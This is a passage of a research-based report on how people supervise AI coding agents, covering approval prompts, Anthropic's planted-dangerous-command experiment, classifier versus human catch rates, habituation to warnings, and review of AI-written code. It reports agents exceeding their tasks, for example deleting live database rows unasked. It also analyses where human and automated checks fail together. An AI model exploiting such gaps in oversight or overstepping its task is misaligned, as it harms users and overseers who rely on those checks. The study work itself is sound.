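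This expertise also differs from long use of a tool. Someone with 1,000 Claude Code sessions can still be a novice at payment systems. A developer's standing in a particular project is a further kind of experience. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents and found that core developers engaged more deeply in reviews, while peripheral developers tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. Knowing the code may make people check more, even if long use of the agent makes them approve more automatically.

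The February study also found a less reassuring pattern in the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build products. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds, as Anthropic points out, and complex work isn't always risky. But the most complex tasks included writing a compiler and searching for unknown security flaws, where a mistake can be hard to see afterwards.

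There is good evidence that experienced users supervise AI systems differently, but it is still unknown whether they catch as many faults as they did at the start.

### The same developers six months apart

Following the same people over time avoids bias from who stays, provided few drop out. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 who qualified the first time, 95 also completed the second survey. They resembled those who dropped out on the six characteristics compared, including experience and role.

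The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on six activities. The balance shifted modestly from creating (designing, writing and restructuring code) towards verifying (reviewing, testing and debugging). No single activity changed by a statistically significant amount, partly because some engineers' ratings rose while others' fell. For code review, 40% gave a higher rating than six months earlier, and 23% gave a lower one.

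Their comments were just as divided. One engineer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier and doing far more fact-checking. Another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Familiarity therefore seems to dull scrutiny in some engineers and teach others what to check.

The engineers reported impressions rather than measured time, and they may have spent more time on verification because there was more code to verify, not because they checked each change more carefully. Most of them were also using assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and 82% changed their combination of tools between the surveys. Awan's later before-and-after study did not measure how much freedom developers gave their agents. Park and colleagues call for longer observation of how people supervise agents.

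### Distrust on paper

Most surveys find widespread distrust of AI among developers, which counts against the idea that they delegate more because they trust agents more. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), the company Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work. Sonar reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

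Sonar, which sells tools that check code, calls this a "verification gap" in its press release (Sonar, 2026). The size of the gap depends on how the company counted. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate two statements, one about trusting that AI code is correct and one about always checking it. The 96% is everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trust it, including people who somewhat agreed. The 48% includes only those who "completely agreed" that they always check, and another 27% somewhat agreed. These answers don't support the claim in the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code.

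The remaining 25% did not even somewhat agree that they always check AI code. Only 4% of the whole sample trusted AI code completely, so even by this stricter count, at least 21% neither trusted it completely nor claimed to check it every time.

Some developers who skip checks may be doing so sensibly, for example only on prototypes. Sonar asked about AI code in general, so its survey doesn't show which checks people skipped. Prototypes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 58% of respondents said their team or company used AI on business-critical or mission-critical software.

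The effort of reviewing AI code may be another reason. In the same survey, 38% said it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Cloudsmith in which 67% of developers said they actively review code before deployment. Sonar's question was stricter because it used the word "always" and asked about committing, which comes before deployment, so a developer could truthfully answer yes to Cloudsmith and no to Sonar. Both companies relied on developers' own accounts and did not observe their work.

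### Feeling faster while working slower

Calibrated trust requires developers to learn from experience how well a tool works for them. An experiment from early 2025 showed that they can badly misjudge a tool's effect on their speed.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced developers. They brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models of the time.

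Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the real times, but they misjudged the effect of AI, and doing the work did little to correct that.

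This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because developers can misjudge how much time a tool saves and still correctly reject bad code. These developers overestimated the time saved, but they accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Still, time is far easier to check than a hidden security flaw, so a developer's feeling that an agent rarely makes serious mistakes deserves at least as much suspicion as an estimate of time saved.

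METR (2026) did not find the same slowdown in a second experiment, which began in August 2025. It estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers now refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

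Between 30% and 50% of the participants withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. In early 2026 it also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI (METR, 2026). It asked about value because people with AI may choose different tasks as well as finish the same ones sooner. Survey answers are easier to collect than data from timed tasks, but they depend on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in the first trial.

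## Approving an agent's actions

Developers' impressions of their own supervision are unreliable, but researchers can measure supervision more directly by planting a dangerous request among an agent's permission prompts and counting how many people approve it. When Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a dangerous command.

### What a prompt requires of its reader

Before a coding agent acts, the program that runs it checks each proposed action against a set of rules. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without the user's approval. In manual mode, most other actions bring up a prompt where the user can allow the action once, refuse it, or add an allow-rule that approves similar actions in future.

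An approval prompt prevents harm only if the developer works out what the action would do, compares that with what they wanted, and refuses when the two don't match. A developer who approves every action loses time to the prompts and gets no protection from them.

Even users who are willing to read approval prompts may not have enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user has to open the script to find out what it does.

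In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's approval decisions improve when they have better information. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that only the agent's earlier steps revealed. In one scenario, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request seems fine unless the volunteer knows that the agent filled the file with complete invoice rows.

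| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

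Only 20 people used each version, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The improvement from the first row to the last is much larger, but reading time doubled, so a developer with 60 prompts a day would spend about 33 minutes on them instead of 16. Even with the best version, people who had no other work to do approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

### The experiment with a planted command

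Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

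The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
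| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two would have stopped 943 commands. That is 800 more than the tester would have stopped alone, but only 6 more than the classifier alone, raising the classifier's catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were also less useful as a second check than their overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, but they refused only 6. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the cases were unrelated, so the commands the classifier missed probably also tended to look harmless to people. A company that assumed independence would expect 9.5% of dangerous commands to get past both checks, but 10.4% did. The error is small here only because the testers caught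 so few dangerous commands overall.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report how the researchers chose when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline would reflect that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

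Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had matched the early refusal rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved about 874.

The result probably doesn't carry over directly to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, discusses a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. This problem affects the testers but not the classifier, so it also makes the comparison between them less fair. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and dangerous commands in real work are often less obvious.

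Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it was making the case for its own product. It did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post, which reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It also said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment suggests that few people do this, at least in a test environment.

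People performed much better in an independent study with easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually refused about 60% of those seven.

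More than a third of these prompts should have been refused, whereas a whole coding session contained only one planted command. There were also only 18 prompts, written in plain language. Some of the extra actions were mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12, so a participant who approved one may have wanted it.

In a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through, so people saw prompts only for the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. They still approved 46% of those excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group, so removing harmless prompts did not by itself make people stricter. A third group set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

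### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post. The company says such a high rate suggests that many users approve without thinking. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the actions are safe and careful users would approve them too.

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the other 99.5%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random approves 97% and will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. The much better reviewer has the higher approval rate here, and telling the two apart requires checking their decisions on planted or known dangers.

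Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want to read prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice gives an agent almost the same freedom. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% had at some point skipped permission checks entirely or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

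An allow-rule can be a sensible choice. A developer who permits one code formatter makes a single, considered decision about a tool they know. But a rule that permits all Python scripts also covers scripts the agent has not yet written, so the developer can't have judged what those scripts will do.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose the mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Both figures also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more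 readily in one mode than in the other.

### Why plans get more pushback

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. So the same people do object when they want something changed.

A plan describes the approach in ordinary language before the agent does the work, so it is easy to change. To judge an approval prompt, a developer has to predict what a command will do, often while busy with something else. A task may also have one plan and dozens of prompts, so approving plans has less chance to become a habit.

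Plans also let developers catch the problems they most often step in to correct. When Wu and colleagues asked respondents why they intervene while an agent is working, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is easier to see in a plan than in a single command, which shows much less of where the work is heading.

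Developers probably reject many plans because they disagree with the design, not because they spotted a danger. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but how often they catch dangerous steps in them is unknown, because Anthropic planted its commands only in permission prompts.

### Repeated warnings

In psychology, habituation is a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times. The attention model described earlier attributes lapses to a run of uneventful outcomes. Research on computer security warnings suggests that seeing the same image repeatedly also contributes to them.

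*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported two experiments on repeated warnings. In the first, 15 people viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. As the warnings repeated, people looked at fewer points on each one, both within a session and from day to day. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Another scanner study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), found that visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

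The second experiment measured what 102 students did over three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones from a store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list. They saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average. Students whose screens always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose screens kept changing, the rate fell only to 76%.

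Repetition of the same image seems to account for much of the decline, since the changing screens prevented about two-thirds of it. The apps never harmed either group, so the students may have reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't matter, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the groups. The students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, so ignorance does not explain their mistakes.

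Permission prompts for coding agents are probably more vulnerable to habituation than the app store's screens. About a third of those screens were risky, while dangerous commands are rare among an agent's requests. A developer may also see more prompts in an hour than the students saw in a week, and a dangerous prompt can differ from a harmless one by only a few characters.

People do not ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. Users continued past about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. They clicked through the most common type of connection error more often and faster than rarer types. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, but point out that someone who clicks through may have made an informed choice.

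Firefox warned about malicious sites only when there was good reason to suspect a threat, and its warnings were almost always right. An agent's permission prompts appear whenever an action falls outside the rules, even if nothing seems wrong with it. The success of Firefox's warnings is a reason to interrupt people rarely and for good cause, but it doesn't show that people will read a prompt for every command.

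### Who reads the prompts closely

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve them by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, because a new one needs a click every ten seconds.

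Respondents also said they adjust their care to the risk. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others, and 64% do the same when a request is unexpected. This would be a good use of limited attention, but only if they read enough of each request to notice that it is risky or unexpected. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so designers shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If a tool turned repeated careless approvals into a permanent allow-rule, users would lose the chance to notice their mistake on the next request.

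In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Careful code reviewers, as described earlier, hardly differed from other developers, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from less than half the odds of approving without close review to about 40% higher odds. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

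Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of incidents they hear about and the number of actions they approve. Some of the better-informed developers may instead watch the agent's output and step in when something goes wrong. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

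Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other protections, such as restricting what the agent could access. The developers who delegate the most may therefore give approval prompts the least attention.

These findings come from developers' own accounts at a single point in time, so they can't show that awareness or freedom causes careless approval. Wu and colleagues did not ask about allow-rules. They also do not count approval without close review as a mistake, since it may be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. That reasoning is weaker when the agent wants to read passwords or run destructive commands.

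Some developers return to manual approval when the stakes rise. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of promotional customer stories from Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro also checks by hand before an agent's review comments go to colleagues. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

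This advice assumes that people read a few important prompts much better than the testers read a long series of mostly routine ones. The higher catch rate early in the sessions slightly supports that assumption, but a reviewer who stops only 17% of dangerous commands is still poor protection for a live database.

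## Reviewing code that an AI wrote

The code an agent writes, unlike the commands it runs, usually has to pass a review before it reaches users. The reviewer reads the pull request's description to learn what the change should do, then reads the diff and some of the surrounding code, checks whether the tests cover the risky parts, and sometimes runs the program. They then approve the change, ask for corrections, or leave comments without deciding. Besides catching faults, review spreads knowledge of the code through a team and helps new members learn it, as Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*.

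### Why AI-written code is hard to review

Reviewers now have more to read. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, half the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) mentions a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day.

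AI-written code can also look right when it isn't. Suppose an agent adds discounts to an invoicing system. The code is tidy and passes its tests, but it rounds every line of an invoice, while the company has always rounded only the total. Nobody wrote that rule down, and a reviewer who doesn't know it won't notice the mistake. The tests won't catch it either, because the agent wrote them with the same wrong assumption.

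If a colleague had written the change by hand, they would at least remember choosing to round each line when the reviewer asked why. A developer who gave the job to an agent may not learn of that choice until the reviewer asks. Baltes and colleagues quote one reviewer who felt like the first human to look at the code.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. In response to an open question about what makes these harder to approve than human-written ones, 158 people gave reasons. About 41% of them said the AI lacked knowledge of the project, and 29% described code that looked convincing but was wrong. About 30% could not tell what the author had intended or whether anyone understood the change, and 27% mentioned the size of the change or the volume of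 work. Because the question assumed that AI-written changes are harder to approve, the answers are better evidence of why reviewers struggle than of how many do.

### Experiments with programmers and reviewers

In an early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security-related tasks in up to three programming languages to 47 participants, some of whom had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. In a similar early experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than people without one.

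Today's models are far better than those assistants, so the fault rates are out of date. The mismatch between confidence and security may have lasted longer, since it depends partly on how people judge code they didn't write.

Programmers can also learn from an assistant. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025), a Saarland University study of 19 programmers, compared pairs of people with people who worked with the assistant GitHub Copilot, and found that knowledge passed between the partners in both settings. Somebody who has worked through a problem with an assistant may therefore be able to explain the result, but a reviewer who opens an agent's finished pull request has not worked through the problem with the agent.

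In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested reviewers by planting 48 problems in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The problems ranged from duplicated code to logic errors, such as a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Twenty-nine people, all but one of them working developers, wrote the 72 reviews that the researchers analysed.

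Participants did a third of the reviews without help. They started another third from a review by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time, and the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this complete list themselves but told participants that it was generated automatically.

| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Planted problems reported (typical share) |
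|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% |
| Complete list of planted problems | 9.6 | 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, so the people who started from them added very little. If they had found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, just as unaided reviewers found half of the whole set, they would have reported about 71%. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median and assumes that the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others.

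The most likely explanation is automation bias. People who started from ChatGPT's review mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers. The reviewers with ChatGPT's help still found some issues themselves. On average, their final reviews included 7.1 issues from ChatGPT and nearly five of their own. Two outside developers rated the extra issues that ChatGPT raised as less serious than the planted ones.

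Neither kind of help saved time or made reviewers more confident. Even with the complete list, people had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. The complete list probably resembles today's AI reviewers more closely than GPT-4's comments do, but it contained no mistakes or gaps, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice the one serious fault that an excellent AI reviewer misses. The simulator studies suggest that this situation would cause the most trouble.

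The results are also imprecise because each condition had 24 reviews. They are compatible with ChatGPT's review having any effect from halving to doubling the odds that a person reports a planted problem. The programs had at most 528 lines and needed no special knowledge, so the participants didn't face anything like the unwritten rounding rule.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

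The researchers attribute only part of the rise to AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that adopting and continuing to use AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
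|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also tripled. Roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before, and about four times as many went without a written comment from a human reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The data don't show how many of these approvals were careless.

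Part of the shift was deliberate. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so people didn't have to look at them.

Although human review was lighter, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

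### How better code can leave more faults

The number of faults that reach users depends on the volume of changes, the quality of the code and the quality of the review:

missed faults = changes × fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month, 10% of them contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. The team misses 100 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 faulty changes a month. A year later, better agents have halved the fault rate to 5%, but the team now reviews 200 changes a month, and its hurried reviewers catch only 45% of the faulty ones. It now misses 200 × 0.05 × 0.55 = 5.5 a month.

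Users encounter more faults even though the fault rate before review has halved. The volume of code has doubled, so there are still ten faulty changes, and the whole increase comes from weaker review. If reviewers had still caught 60% of faults, the number missed would have stayed at 4. Each change is still safer than before, because the share of changes that reach users with a fault has fallen from 4% to 2.75%.

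Researchers know much more about the number of changes than about the other two terms. *Agentic Code Review*, an essay on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, gives one estimate of the fault rate. It reports that the company CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests in December 2025 and found roughly 1.7 times as many issues in those with an AI co-author as in those by people alone. If serious faults rose in the same proportion, from 10 to 17 in every 100 changes, reviewers would have to catch about 76% of them instead of 60% to keep the number of missed faults at 4. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and models have improved since. The tasks may also have differed, since nobody assigned them at random to people and AI.

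The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* handled 3.1 times as many changes as before. Its users would have encountered more faults unless the share of changes with a missed fault fell by about two-thirds. The study did not measure that share, so the best available substitute is how often developers reverted a change.

### What a steady revert rate can mean

A team reverts a change only if it contains a fault that the reviewer misses, somebody later notices the fault, and the team decides to undo the change. Leaving aside reverts for other reasons, this gives:

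revert rate = fault rate × (1 − catch rate) × share of missed faults that lead to a revert

Very different situations can produce the same revert rate. In each row below, the team reverts 2% of its changes. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Fault rate | Catch rate | Missed faults that lead to a revert | Missed faults per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 60% | 50% | 4 |
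| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| Worse code, better review | 20% | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer faults noticed | 10% | 20% | 25% | 8 |

In the bottom row, twice as many faults reach users as before, but the revert rate stays the same because people notice or undo a smaller share of them. That share could fall if the faults become subtler, for example because agents stop making the errors that crash a program but still misunderstand unwritten rules. It could also fall if developers know the code less well and take longer to connect a customer's complaint with the change that caused it.

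A team may also repair a fault instead of reverting the change. With an agent, a repair may take only a few minutes, so the revert rate could fall even if people notice as many faults as before. At the company that doubled its output, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times on the same measure. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones written by AI. They also identified fixes partly from pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

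A steady revert rate therefore rules out some bad outcomes but not others. If AI-written changes had often broken the product within days, the company would probably have reverted more of them. A slow leak of customer data, or code that nobody can safely change next year, would not necessarily affect the rate. Because the company's total output tripled, it undid more changes than before even with a slightly lower revert rate.

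Companies could learn more by counting the defects that reach production, although this count also misses faults that nobody notices. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track such defects, and 24% said theirs track no measures of code review.

### Whether reviewers are stricter with AI code

Many reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code, which should help them catch more problems. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 11% said they trusted them more. Most (61%) said they need more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request.

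If they could not verify part of a change in time, 44% of the same people said they would block an AI-written change until somebody resolved the question, compared with 19% for a human colleague's change. They were also less willing to accept tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes. For human changes, 41% said that tests of the risky behaviour most often persuade them to approve, compared with 24% for AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human changes.

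Working through the critical cases seems to reflect calibrated trust, because an agent's tests may share its mistakes, but it takes time that reviewers increasingly lack. The respondents reported using different methods to check AI-written code, but not more of them.

A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examines who does the extra review work. Both papers use the same sample, so they count as one survey. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Many had begun to shift some of the work back to the people who submit the pull requests. Two-thirds require an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they look at it, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. About 65% postpone or skip pull requests with vague, AI-generated descriptions.

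The survey also asked how willing people were to accept a change that had passed its tests, without further explanation:

| Type of change | Likely to accept if a human wrote it | Likely to accept if an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

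Rahman and colleagues warn that the survey probably overstates these differences. The question about AI always came second and used slightly different wording, so respondents could see that the survey was comparing AI with humans. They may also have pictured an unknown open-source contributor when they thought of AI and a trusted colleague when they thought of a human.

An experiment at Microsoft avoided this problem. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 of the company's engineers each review four short pieces of code in October and November 2025. A label showed whether the author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. The researchers randomized the labels but kept the code the same.

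The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. A senior title improved the ratings of identical code. Nearly all the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. In an earlier study that Butler and colleagues discuss, reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated authors who used AI as less competent, but the lower ratings came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

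Familiarity with AI may therefore remove the suspicion that people report in surveys. However, some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message beside the code. The label also named a human author who had used AI as a tool, rather than an agent working alone. An experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, also found no clear effect of an AI label on whether people accepted a change.

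Stricter attitudes and equal ratings don't show how many faults people catch. In the Microsoft experiment, three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published analysis covers ratings and comments, not the share of bugs found. Some early participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one.

### Stricter than for human code, but looser than before

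Records of real reviews give some support to the claim that AI-written code gets extra scrutiny. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. Over the same period, human review became less thorough across the company. Reviewers can be slightly stricter with AI-written code than with human code and still check both less than they used to.

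The repositories of AI developers show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that build AI or run notable AI projects. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, when AI use was not yet detectable. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

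The fall in comments per line exaggerates the loss of attention if changes have grown. A reviewer who writes three comments on every pull request, whatever its size, will write half as many per line when the size doubles. Some changes in the "other" group probably also contained undetected AI-written code. But neither problem explains why fewer AI-assisted pull requests received an independent review.

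In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers of agents' pull requests approved more and commented less as they gained experience. Experienced reviewers asked agents for changes about half as often as they had at the start. Between January and July 2025, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 31% to 42%. The rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

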